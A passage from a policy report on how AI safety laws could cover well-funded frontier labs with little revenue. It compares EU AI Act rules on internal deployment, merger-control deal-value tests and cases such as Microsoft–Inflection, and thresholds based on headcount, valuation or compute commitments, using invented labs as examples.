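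Two proposals for federal law would go further. Anthropic's would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights, even if nobody is hurt, which the state laws do not. It would also require a public risk report every six months, covering every model the developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. The comparison is with the developer's public models, so a lab that has none could argue that it doesn't apply, while a regulator could reply that any capable model is riskier than no model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, avoids the problem by defining deployment to include internal use. It would also let officials halt the internal use of a dangerous model in an emergency, for 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend the order.

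The EU's AI Act mainly covers AI placed on the market, and a model that stays inside the lab has not been placed on the market in the ordinary sense. Pistillo nevertheless considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The Act also applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can mean supplying it for their own use. It extends to companies in the EU that use AI systems and to some systems whose output is used there. These provisions could cover in-house tools, but the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk apply to models rather than systems.

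By contrast, the Act's exclusions for scientific research and for work done before release clearly apply to a lab that is measuring how well a new model works. It is less clear that they apply to a lab where the model has written most of the code for a year, since the lab is then using the model as well as studying it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies this blurred line between research and deployment as a structural gap that could leave internal systems already in use entirely outside the rules.

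According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI might struggle to show that an in-house model that helps run ChatGPT is not essential to that service. SSI has no product or service, so its model cannot be essential to one. The preamble only guides interpretation, but it gives a lab with no products a better claim to exemption than a competitor using an equally capable model in the same way.

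The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and it requires developers that follow it to describe how they have used a model internally, including to develop and evaluate other models. But developers prepare this description for a model they are bringing to market, so the AI Office might not learn about years of in-house use until a lab prepares a release, and might never learn about it if the lab releases nothing.

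SSI has no offices in the EU, so the Act largely doesn't cover its in-house work, however a court reads these clauses. AMI Labs is in Paris, so if it built a highly capable model and used it only for its own research, a European court would be more likely to have to interpret the clauses in its case than in SSI's.

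## How does competition law catch valuable companies with little revenue?

Competition law faced the problem of valuable companies without sales several years before AI safety law did. Several countries responded with deal-value tests, which require companies to notify authorities of a merger based on the price paid. These tests cover many startups whose revenue is too low to meet a turnover test. Most also require the target to do business in the country. That condition kept the German authority from reviewing two of the most important AI deals so far.

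### Turnover and the WhatsApp purchase

Under merger control, companies planning a large acquisition must notify a competition authority and get its permission before completing the deal. Authorities can't examine every small acquisition, so the law needs a quick way to identify the deals that matter. Turnover is a convenient test partly because sales records show which countries a company's customers are in.

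The German federal government's bill to reform its competition act, the *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), says that turnover thresholds are meant to limit review to mergers that matter to the whole economy, but accepts that turnover is only partly related to a merger's effect on competition. Sales usually reflect a company's competitive strength fairly well in established markets, but they are a poor guide to the strength of a young company that has yet to charge for its product.

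In February 2014, Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million users. The price was roughly 1,900 times WhatsApp's revenue for the previous year, which was about $10 million. The main EU test required at least two of the companies in a deal to have more than €250 million each in EU turnover, and WhatsApp had far less.

The deal also fell below the turnover thresholds of most European countries, according to *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany* (Sauermann, 2019), an account by an official of the German competition authority. The $19 billion deal between two of the world's largest messaging services came before the European Commission, the EU's main competition authority, almost by luck. A few countries' rules did cover it, and Facebook could ask for a single EU review in place of several national ones. The Commission cleared the purchase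 that October.

### Tests based on the price

Germany and Austria added deal-value tests in 2017. Germany's test applies when the companies together have more than €500 million in worldwide turnover, one of them (usually the buyer) has more than €50 million in turnover in Germany, the price exceeds €400 million, and the target has substantial operations in Germany. The price includes everything of monetary value that the seller receives, plus any debts the buyer takes on. Austria set its price threshold at €200 million, according to the National Law Review's *German-Austrian Draft Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds for Pre-Merger Notification* (2018).

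US law already covered deals like Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 uses the size of the transaction. Under the current thresholds, listed in Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*, companies must generally report any deal worth more than $535.5 million. They must also report a deal worth more than $133.9 million if one party has at least $26.8 million in sales or total assets and the other has about ten times as much. The government adjusts these figures every year, and it raised the upper one by almost 6 percent in 2026. The state AI laws have no annual adjustment for their $500 million revenue threshold.

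Larkspur, the invented lab with $4 million in revenue, would easily meet the American merger rules' test for the smaller party because it has about $3.5 billion in unspent cash. Large assets are enough to meet that test, however low a company's sales. The EU's definition of a small company has the opposite effect, since low revenue can keep a company in the small category despite its large assets.

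India's test took effect in September 2024 and applies to deals above 20 billion rupees, about $240 million at the time. The target must also have substantial business operations in India. A digital service meets that condition if at least a tenth of its worldwide users, turnover or merchandise sales are in India. Because the condition uses percentages, it can give odd results for a company with very few customers. If Larkspur's only pilot customer were in India, all of its users would be there and it would meet the condition.

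The table applies these tests to a purchase of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at $32 billion, its reported valuation in 2025. It assumes the buyer is a large technology company with sales in all four countries. Such a purchase is plausible, since the press reported that year that Meta had tried to buy the lab.

| Test | Price threshold | Local condition | Would the buyer have to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
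| Germany, current law | €400 million | Substantial operations in Germany | Probably not |
| Germany, 2026 bill | €400 million | Substantial operations now, or expected | Only if SSI were likely to enter the German market soon |
| Austria | €200 million | Significant activity in Austria | Probably not |
| India | 20 billion rupees | A tenth of users, turnover or merchandise sales in India, for a digital service | No |
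| United States | $535.5 million | None for an American target | Yes |

The price is far above the threshold in every row. Only the local condition separates the American result from the others.

### What counts as local activity

International law expects a country to have a real connection to a sale between two foreign companies before reviewing it. The buyer's local turnover is not enough, because a company such as Microsoft has large sales almost everywhere. Without a condition on the target, Microsoft would have to notify Germany whenever it bought an expensive business, even one with customers only in Ohio. American law deals with this by exempting many purchases of foreign companies that have few sales or assets in the United States.

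If the target has no turnover, officials need another way to tell where it does business. The two authorities' joint advice, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde's *Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds for Mandatory Pre-merger Notification* (2018), addresses this problem. According to Sauermann, who helped write it, officials can count an online service's monthly users. For a company that is still developing its product, they can consider research in the country, but only if it is likely to lead to something the company can sell, which excludes basic research.

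Two early drug cases show how much activity in Germany counted as substantial. In one, the target had two clinical trials partly in Germany and two research partnerships, and a quarter of its future EU patients were likely to live in Germany. The authority accepted this as substantial activity. In the other, the target had contracted eight German test centres for a late-stage trial but had not yet recruited any patients. The authority agreed that the research was close enough to the market but judged the German part too small.

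Officials and courts have since read the condition more broadly. Freshfields' *Revised guidance on the Austrian and German transaction value threshold* says that revised guidance from the end of 2021 lets authorities consider indirect customers and data processing, which makes it harder for companies to tell whether they must notify. In June 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Meta's purchase of Kustomer, a maker of customer-service software. According to the German government's summary, the ruling excludes only targets whose activity in Germany is marginal. Kustomer met the condition partly because Meta might be able to use data about the German customers of Kustomer's clients.

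SSI would probably fail the local-activity test even on this generous reading. It has no users, customers or German office, and a competition official would see much of its work as basic research. Thinking Machines Lab is more likely to count as active in Germany because it sells Tinker, its service for adapting models, but outsiders don't know how many German customers it has.

### Illumina and Grail

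The European Commission tried to close the gap without a deal-value test. Its attempt ended in the EU's highest court.

Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing machines, founded Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer, and spun it off in 2016. Illumina bought the company back for $7.1 billion in 2021 (Stockwatch, 2024). Grail had no revenue in Europe, so the purchase fell below the merger-review thresholds of the EU and its member states.

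The Commission used Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a member state ask it to examine a merger too small for ordinary EU review. Lawmakers included the article largely for countries without merger control of their own. For years the Commission discouraged referrals from countries whose own laws did not cover the deal, but in 2021 it began to invite them. France referred the Grail purchase, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request. The Commission accepted the request on 19 April 2021, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), the French competition authority.

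Illumina completed the purchase while the Commission was still investigating. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's right to review the deal. The Commission then blocked it in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for not waiting.

On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may not "encourage or accept" referrals from national authorities that could not examine the deal under their own law. The judges stressed predictability. Thresholds exist so that companies can work out in advance whether they have to notify a deal, and to whom. Companies could not do this if any authority in Europe could refer any deal to the Commission.

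The fine lapsed (Illumina, 2024), but the victory came too late to save the merger because Illumina had spun Grail off again in June 2024, keeping a 14.5 percent stake.

Countries can still give themselves wider powers after the judgment. Some national laws let an authority review a deal below the thresholds, and a country with this power can still refer the deal to the European Commission. Italy did so in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips. The Commission cleared the purchase, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

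The ruling has no force in the United States, but it is a warning for AI regulators who hope to extend a size test by interpretation. New York's AI office, for example, might try to use its general power over reporting to reach frontier developers with no revenue. A developer could argue, as Illumina did, that the legislature set a threshold so that companies would know whether the law applied to them. It would be safer to amend the act clearly than to rely on a broad interpretation of it.

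### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI was effectively a pre-revenue frontier lab. Founded in 2022, it raised more than a billion dollars and released a chatbot called Pi, which earned little. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives these facts in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under new management.

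Seven EU member states asked the Commission to examine the arrangement under Article 22. Two weeks before the Commission's deadline, the Court of Justice ruled on Grail, and all seven withdrew their requests, according to a Commission statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then had to decide whether it could review the arrangement under German law. It announced its conclusions in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024).

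The authority first asked whether hiring people can be a merger at all. It read Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders, and concluded that hiring the staff and licensing the technology together amounted to a takeover in practice. This seems right for an AI lab. Inflection's competitive strength lay in its researchers and what they knew how to build, and a rule limited to share purchases would have let Microsoft acquire both without review. The reasoning depends on the hiring and the licence together, so a company that recruits twenty researchers from a competitor has not necessarily merged with it.

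The authority found that Microsoft had paid more than €400 million. It did not publish the sum, but press reports put it at about $650 million, or roughly €600 million. The price part of the test worked as intended, because the payment was well over the threshold even though Pi's revenue would have been a poor measure of the deal's importance.

The review failed on the last condition, which required Inflection to have substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft took over. The authority judged that Pi had too few German users. That is plausible for a young chatbot from California, but the authority gave no number, so outsiders can't check how close the case was. The condition itself suits this kind of deal poorly, because Microsoft wanted a team that could build models for its own products rather than Pi's users. Those products have a great many users in Germany.

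An inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had already failed on the same condition. The Bundeskartellamt assumed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. OpenAI did little business in Germany at either date, since ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022. Millions of Germans went on to use it, but only after the deals that had given Microsoft its influence.

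Britain's competition authority has more flexible rules and did review the Inflection deal. It cleared the deal in September 2024, so the gap in Germany's rules probably didn't allow a harmful merger in this case.

### How many deals the tests caught

Germany's price-based test brought in few notifications, although critics had warned of a flood of foreign deals. Sauermann reports eight notifications under the new test in 2017 and ten in 2018, about 0.7 percent of the 2,686 notifications in those two years. The companies withdrew seven of the 18 because the test turned out not to apply, usually for lack of activity in Germany. The authority cleared the other eleven after an initial review. In Austria, 17 of 481 notifications in 2018 came from the new test, about 3.5 percent.

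The total in Germany has since reached about 130, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. The German government expects about 32 such cases a year under its bill, two more than without the bill. It expects about 30 of them to be so clearly harmless that companies can skip the full notification.

So the tests catch few deals, and most of those raise no concern. That is a minor fault in a screening rule if screening takes little effort, but it does show that a high price alone is weak evidence of harm to competition. France considered and rejected a deal-value test in 2018, partly because its competition authority expected few problem cases and doubted that the test would catch them all. The German record gives some support to both points. None of the first 18 notifications led to an in-depth investigation,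 and the test later missed the OpenAI and Inflection deals, the two that the German government now cites as reasons for changing it.

Counting cases may understate the German test's benefit, because a buyer that expects a review may never propose the worst deals, and nobody can count deals that were never proposed. Economists have found that some companies make "killer acquisitions", buying young competitors to shut down their products, and the test may have discouraged some of these.

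### Germany's reform

The German bill would let the authority review a purchase if the target is likely to have substantial operations in Germany in the future. The forecast would normally cover no more than two years, and at most three to five in exceptional cases. A&O Shearman's *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026) points out that this modest change in wording could make AI partnerships much easier to examine. Inflection might well have qualified, since it already had a chatbot that people in Germany could use. SSI would be less likely to qualify because it may release nothing for years and, according to the bill's explanatory notes, prediction gets harder the further a product is from the market.

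The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, had also proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million, as Noerr reports. The government kept it at €400 million. The Monopolies Commission, an expert body that advises the government, had suggested dropping the local condition. That would cover SSI, but also many foreign companies with little connection to Germany.

To limit the burden, the bill lets companies submit a short notice instead of a full filing. They describe their businesses, any overlap between them and the reasons for the deal, and the authority has two weeks to ask for more. The main German industry federation, BDI, objects in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* that the wider test creates new uncertainty. A&O Shearman expects many buyers to prepare a full filing anyway in case the authority asks for one. *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen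 zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026) reports that experts were still divided at a parliamentary hearing on 14 October 2026.

### A market-value test without a deal

The EU's Digital Markets Act is closer to what an AI safety law would need, because it puts continuing duties on companies whether or not they are being acquired. It regulates "gatekeepers", large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act presumes that a company is big enough if it had either at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion over the last year. Its platform must also operate in at least three member states and have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, normally for three years running.

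The Act accepts an equivalent fair market value for a company without publicly traded shares. The Commission relied on market value to designate ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance objected that most of its value came from its business in China, but the General Court rejected the argument in July 2024. The court reasoned that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its financial strength and potential to earn money from those users.

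The ByteDance ruling shows that a regulator can apply a value test to a private company and defend it in court. But ByteDance was worth well over €75 billion by any reasonable estimate, so the case didn't require a precise valuation. The Act's user thresholds would also exclude every lab that keeps its models in-house, even one valued at more than €75 billion.

### What would carry over to a safety law

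Competition authorities need a company's value on only one day, and the buyer and seller supply it. Under a safety law, regulators would need to know whether a lab is covered on every day it trains or runs a dangerous model, including long periods when nobody is selling shares. Larkspur was valued at $10 billion after its first funding round and $30 billion after its second, a year later. Its average value between the rounds would be $10 billion if regulators used the latest price and $20 billion if they assumed a steady rise, so a $15 billion threshold would cover Larkspur only under the second method.

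American startups that grant stock options usually commission an independent appraisal of their ordinary shares at least once a year to avoid tax trouble. A regulator could ask for this appraisal. It tends to be lower than the price in a funding round, because investors usually buy shares with extra rights, so a law would have to specify which figure counts.

A lab's valuation can also fall while it still has its model, perhaps with less money to guard it. A safety law that used valuation would therefore need a rule that once a lab is covered, it stays covered for as long as it keeps a frontier model. Merger control has no such rule because an authority's review ends when it decides on the deal.

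AI safety laws should not adopt the local-activity condition. It makes sense in competition law because a merger harms customers in a particular market, but a stolen model or an engineered pathogen can harm people in countries where the lab never had a customer. A safety law can base its jurisdiction on where the lab trains, stores or runs the model.

The two kinds of law also differ in timing. Merger control applies when a small company loses its independence. Under the American state laws, the revenue gap closes at that point, because the new owner's revenue also counts. The gap is open while the lab stays independent, when there is no takeover to value. A sale of new shares provides a price and a date, but the investors may never gain control. American merger rules can apply to large purchases of voting shares even without control, so federal agencies may already know the terms of some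 labs' funding. They keep merger filings confidential, and state AI regulators would not normally see them.

Germany's short notice may be the most useful part to copy. In merger control, officials review a company that crosses a threshold and can then clear it. In the state AI laws, crossing the revenue threshold triggers every duty at once, which gives legislators a reason to set it high. A valuation threshold could instead decide only which labs must file a few pages stating whether they have begun a frontier training run and how they use the resulting model in-house. The German government estimates that its notice costs a company €6,248 (20 hours of work at €62.40 an hour plus €5,000 in legal fees), about what Larkspur spends in three minutes.

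A safety office would have less information than a competition authority, which can question customers and competitors about a deal. If a lab published nothing, the office would rely largely on what the lab reported. German law imposes fines for false or incomplete information in the notifications it requires. The civil penalties in the American state laws apply only to large frontier developers, so legislators would have to extend them before the office could rely much on a notice from a lab without revenue.

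## Do headcount and valuation say anything about capability?

Headcount and valuation are both some indication of what a lab can build. A frontier model takes a team of skilled people, and investors usually pay more for a lab they expect to succeed. But headcount grows largely with sales, so a staff test would miss mostly the same labs as a revenue test. A valuation test would catch labs without revenue, but it would also catch many companies that train no frontier models, and a valuation can fall by a fifth in two days.

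### Staff numbers and model quality

Few labs publish staff numbers, so any comparison relies on press counts and investors' research. The cleanest comparison is from late 2023, when Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gave headcounts for three developers at about the same time. OpenAI had 770 employees, Anthropic 300 and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, 275. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the strongest public model, Anthropic's Claude 2 came fairly close, and Cohere's models were well behind both.

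| Developer | Date | Staff | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2023 | 85 | Two months before its first public Claude model |
| Cohere | Late 2023 | 275 | Well behind the leaders |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Fairly close to the best |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The best available |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 4,155 | Among the best available |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | July to August 2026 | 33 to more than 50 | None released |

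In late 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere ranked in the same order by staff as by model quality, but the gaps in staff did not match the gaps in quality. Anthropic had 9 percent more people than Cohere and fewer than half as many as OpenAI, although its models were much closer in quality to OpenAI's. Anthropic and Cohere differed far more in funding than in headcount, with Anthropic having raised more than $7 billion and Cohere $435 million, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

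Anthropic's staff grew almost fiftyfold in three years, to the 4,155 listed in a company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues, and its models improved enormously. This is weak evidence for a staff test, because models improved across the industry in those years and a growing company also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. Anthropic built its first Claude model with far fewer staff than the EU's 250-person limit for small and medium-sized companies. A team of 85 starting today could build something much stronger, because it would have faster chips, better published methods and open-weight models to learn from. The teams that a fixed staff threshold misses would therefore become more capable each year.

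Thinking Machines Lab has not published its headcount, but it is almost certainly a small fraction of Anthropic's. Its Inkling 2 Small came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on the code-optimization test described earlier. That is only one task, but the gap was narrower than one would predict from headcount.

### Who counts as staff?

Larkspur, the invented lab, has 90 employees. Suppose it also pays a supplier whose 1,500 contractors write and grade answers for its training data. Under a 500-person threshold, Larkspur is small if the law counts only employees and large if it also counts contractors. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners describe a real supplier of this kind, the former job board Handshake, as "a core data company for the AI ecosystem". A law that counted contractors would need rules for dividing up people who work for several labs at once, and for whether to count the cloud company's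 engineers who keep Larkspur's rented chips running.

Headcount is hard to interpret when a lab is part of a larger company. Google's AI researchers can call on chip designers, data-centre engineers and lawyers who work for other parts of the company. If regulators counted only the lab's own staff, they would understate its resources, and the company could lower the figure further by moving people to another payroll. If they counted everyone at the company, they could infer almost nothing about its AI capability from the total.

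AI-written code further weakens the link between headcount and capability. Anthropic's staff, as noted above, became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. If 20 of 50 people at a small lab were engineers and each did the work of four, the lab would have the output of 110 people on a payroll of 50. It wouldn't need its own frontier model, since it could buy coding agents from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. To the extent that plan succeeds, headcount will become a worse measure of what a lab can do.

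A staff threshold could also discourage safety hiring, because a security engineer counts toward it as much as a salesperson does. A lab just under the limit could stay there by leaving a safety post empty.

### What the California Report advised

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, the working group sorted thresholds into four types by what they measure: the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build a model (training compute), the model itself (its score on a test of finding software flaws) or the model's impact (its number of commercial users). By default, the group advised choosing the type that fits the law's purpose. It thought a staff threshold could suit a law meant to relieve small companies that "may lack the personnel to comply". That reason applies to SSI, which has plenty of money but few people to write reports.

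For frontier AI, however, the group called generic thresholds on the developer "generally undesirable" because they miss small developers of powerful models and cover large companies from other industries. It wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by headcount, but within eight months Anthropic had more than 4,000 employees. The newer labs are now better examples.

The group also proposed checking how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Headcount does well on the first check because a lab knows its staff size before it starts training. Contractors make headcount harder to measure than it may seem. Outsiders can verify it only roughly; the higher published count for SSI is at least 50% above the lower one. Verification matters because, as the group warned, an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for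 themselves whether it covered them, and very few complied.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed that compute thresholds were preferable to thresholds on the developer. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, sent to the group that April, also suggested further checks, such as how closely a proxy tracks the risk and how easily a company can evade it. Headcount tracks the risk poorly and is easy to evade.

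They still favoured special treatment for small businesses, such as asking them to report but not to run the same evaluations as large ones. But they were less worried about holding back innovation in fields with "a few large actors receiving large, stable investments", and gave frontier development as an example. Even with 50 employees, a lab that has raised billions is more like those actors than like an ordinary small business.

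California's legislators took only part of this advice. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite the working group's report, and the law uses a compute threshold. But the legislators also kept a revenue test for developers, and they raised the revenue threshold less than three months after the report appeared.

### What a funding price contains

Headcount and valuation can move in opposite directions, so whether a lab appears to a regulator to be growing or shrinking can depend on which measure the regulator uses. By November 2026 a third of Thinking Machines' team had left, as Стаценко reported, while investors were discussing a valuation roughly four times that of its 2025 round.

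A funding price starts from profits that investors hope for years ahead. In simplified form,

price today = chance of success × value if successful ÷ (1 + required yearly return)^years.

Suppose investors think a lab has a 10 percent chance of being worth $500 billion in eight years and will otherwise be worth nothing. If they want a return of 20 percent a year, the lab is worth 0.1 × $500 billion ÷ 1.2^8, or about $11.6 billion today. If market sentiment improves and they accept 15 percent, it is worth $16.3 billion. The valuation rises by 41 percent without any change in the lab's models, staff or chips.

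When a lab has no product, investors' estimate of its chance of success depends heavily on its founders' reputations. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company with nothing for sale and a $6 billion valuation, details that match Flapping Airplanes. Investors were betting that a handful of researchers could change how machines learn. A founder's fame in business may also raise the estimate. *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a startup that wants to build an "artificial general engineer" for physical products. Few unknown founders could have raised $12 billion, although the article does not separate the effect of Jeff Bezos's name from the other reasons for the valuation.

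Deal terms can also inflate a lab's headline valuation. Startup investors usually have the right to get their money back first if the company is sold. Suppose they pay $1 billion for a tenth of a lab, which gives a headline valuation of $10 billion. If the lab is later sold for $2 billion, they get $1 billion back instead of a tenth of the sale price, $200 million. Because they have this protection, they can agree to a higher share price, and the headline valuation applies that price to ordinary shares that lack the protection.

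Some investors have other reasons to pay. Nvidia was to supply about half of Thinking Machines' new round, according to Dina, and the lab plans to train its frontier models on Nvidia's systems. A chipmaker that expects to sell to the lab can afford a higher price than an investor who gets only the shares.

### Prices that move, go stale or do not exist

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 showed how much investors' mood can affect a company's valuation. The company sold its shares at $83, and they rose above $111 as trading began, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). The next day they traded at $87.28, down about 21 percent. The fall removed roughly $330 billion from Anthropic's market value, ten times SSI's last reported valuation. In Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), the portfolio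 manager Robert Pavlik attributes the slide to doubts about the market rather than the company.

The same share price can give two valuations. Using a price of $87.28 a share, Reuters valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion counting only existing shares, and at $1.6 trillion after adding shares that options and similar rights could create.

Private companies are harder to value. In October 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Racing To Raise $30 Billion Before Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of possibly more than $1.4 trillion. In early November, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put the figure at $1.25 trillion, and six days later Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners still listed the company at $852 billion. The highest figure is 64 percent above the lowest. They probably differ because the first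 is a price OpenAI hoped to get, the second is a reported new price, and the third comes from an older round. A regulator would have to know which deal had closed.

A private lab may have no new price between funding rounds. SSI's last reported valuation is still $32 billion, from the spring of 2025, although Nvidia has since bought a stake on undisclosed terms and SSI expects to increase its computing tenfold. A lab can also put off a valuation by borrowing through notes that later turn into shares. Anthropic has used such notes, and Mowshowitz explains that they distorted its accounts. The notes rose in value with its shares, which produced most of an $80 billion paper loss while the business was generating cash.

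A lab inside a larger company normally has no separate valuation. Alphabet's share price covers Google's search advertising as well as its AI models, and Tangermann makes a similar point about SpaceX, which combines AI with a rocket business. A subsidiary does get its own valuation if it sells shares to outsiders, as Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo has. The AI 100 lists Waymo at $126 billion. Alphabet could avoid a separate valuation for its AI lab by not selling shares in it.

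### The case for valuation

One large advantage of valuation over revenue is that it reflects what investors expect of a company's future. SSI was reportedly valued at $5 billion three months after its founding, when it had no revenue. Investors also have money at stake and sometimes see research that the public does not.

A high valuation also makes it easier to pay for training. New investors' share of a company is the money they put in divided by the valuation after the deal. The upper estimate given earlier for developing a model at the American compute threshold was $1.1 billion. To raise that much, a lab worth $4 billion before the deal must give new investors about 22 percent of the company, while a lab worth $40 billion gives up less than 3 percent. Valuation therefore indicates how much computing a lab could afford next year, even if it has not yet raised the money.

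Some evidence suggests that prices respond to model quality. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue growth disappointed. He thinks traders already knew that its models had for a time fared worse than its competitors'. But the complaints he lists include how long the company kept users' data, which matters to customers but has nothing to do with whether a model can help make a weapon. Traders could also try Anthropic's models, which hardly anyone outside SSI can do with SSI's.

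In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 and OpenAI's at 4.8, and concluded that investors had mispriced one of them. If a specialist can doubt how investors value companies with billions in sales, the valuation of a lab with no sales is even less certain.

### A threshold that catches the wrong company

Suppose a law applied to any AI company worth more than $50 billion. Tallyhouse, an invented firm valued at $60 billion, sells expense software that runs on other developers' models and trains none of its own. Larkspur is worth $30 billion and trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The law would cover Tallyhouse but not Larkspur.

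| Price threshold | Tallyhouse ($60 billion, trains nothing) | Larkspur ($30 billion, trains a frontier model) |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | Rightly exempt | Wrongly exempt |
| $50 billion | Wrongly covered | Wrongly exempt |
| $20 billion | Wrongly covered | Rightly covered |

No valuation threshold classifies both companies correctly, because the one that trains no models has the higher valuation. Tallyhouse's valuation is realistic, since the AI 100 lists Ramp, a finance software company in its "AI Applications" category, at $60 billion. A $50 billion threshold would cover Ramp, which is not known to train frontier models, but would leave out Thinking Machines even if the lab closed its new funding round at the reported valuation.

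Lowering the threshold to $10 billion, roughly Thinking Machines' valuation in 2025, would bring in all of the first eleven companies on the AI 100. Only three of them carry the list's "Foundation Models" tag, and one of those, ElevenLabs, specializes in voices. The lower threshold would also cover Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. According to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion before it had any revenue. Its models may be very important for robotics without posing the risks that the state laws address.

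Adding a compute test would exempt Tallyhouse, as it already exempts the supermarket chain under present laws. The valuation threshold would then decide only which frontier developers get lighter duties, and it would have to be low. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion, probably enough for one frontier project, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion including the new money. A $4 billion threshold would therefore exempt few labs that could afford to pass 10^26 operations, but regulators would still have to settle disputes over each lab's value. A $50 billion threshold would be easier to apply to the largest labs, but it would exempt Larkspur, Thinking Machines and, at its last reported valuation, SSI.

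## Would capital raised or compute commitments identify frontier labs?

A lab needs money to get the chips it uses to train a capable model. Instead of a lab's valuation, legislators could measure the capital it has raised or its compute commitments, which are contracts or announced plans for a stated amount of AI computing. A low enough threshold on either measure would cover Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, whatever their sales. How well such a threshold would identify makers of dangerous models depends on how reliably labs turn money into computing and computing into capable models.

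### What the labs have signed

| Lab | Supplier and date | Size | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | SpaceX, June 2026 | $150 million a month through 2029 | Signed, with an early exit for either side |
| Reflection AI | Nebius, July 2026 | More than $1 billion through 2029 | Signed; exit terms unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia, March 2026 | At least one gigawatt | Announced, without a price |
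| Thinking Machines | Google Cloud, April 2026 | "Single-digit billions" (reported) | Signed; terms not public |
| Thinking Machines | Crusoe, September 2026 | $65 million a year | Signed, for running models |
| SSI | Google, by April 2025 | "Significant quantities" of chips (reported) | Terms unknown |
| SSI | Nvidia, July 2026 | Ten times its earlier computing | Announced, without a price or chip count |

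Reflection's contract with SpaceX is the most informative because the lab itself announced the monthly price, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) puts the payments at about $6.3 billion over the full term. But Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If Reflection had given notice at the first opportunity, it would have paid for about six months, or $900 million, so only a seventh of the $6.3 billion was committed. Now that the first three months are over, only the payments for the next 90 days, about $450 million, are committed.

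Other SpaceX customers have the same exit clause. According to SpaceX's stock market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A law that counted compute commitments would have to specify whether it meant all payments over the full term or only those a lab would still owe if it cancelled.

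The monthly rate is a better guide to what Reflection can train. $150 million a month rents roughly 41,000 to 68,000 GB300 chips at the $3 to $5 an hour assumed earlier. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 17 to 28 days at 40 percent utilization. Reflection has rented enough computing to cross the American states' threshold if it uses the chips for one large run.

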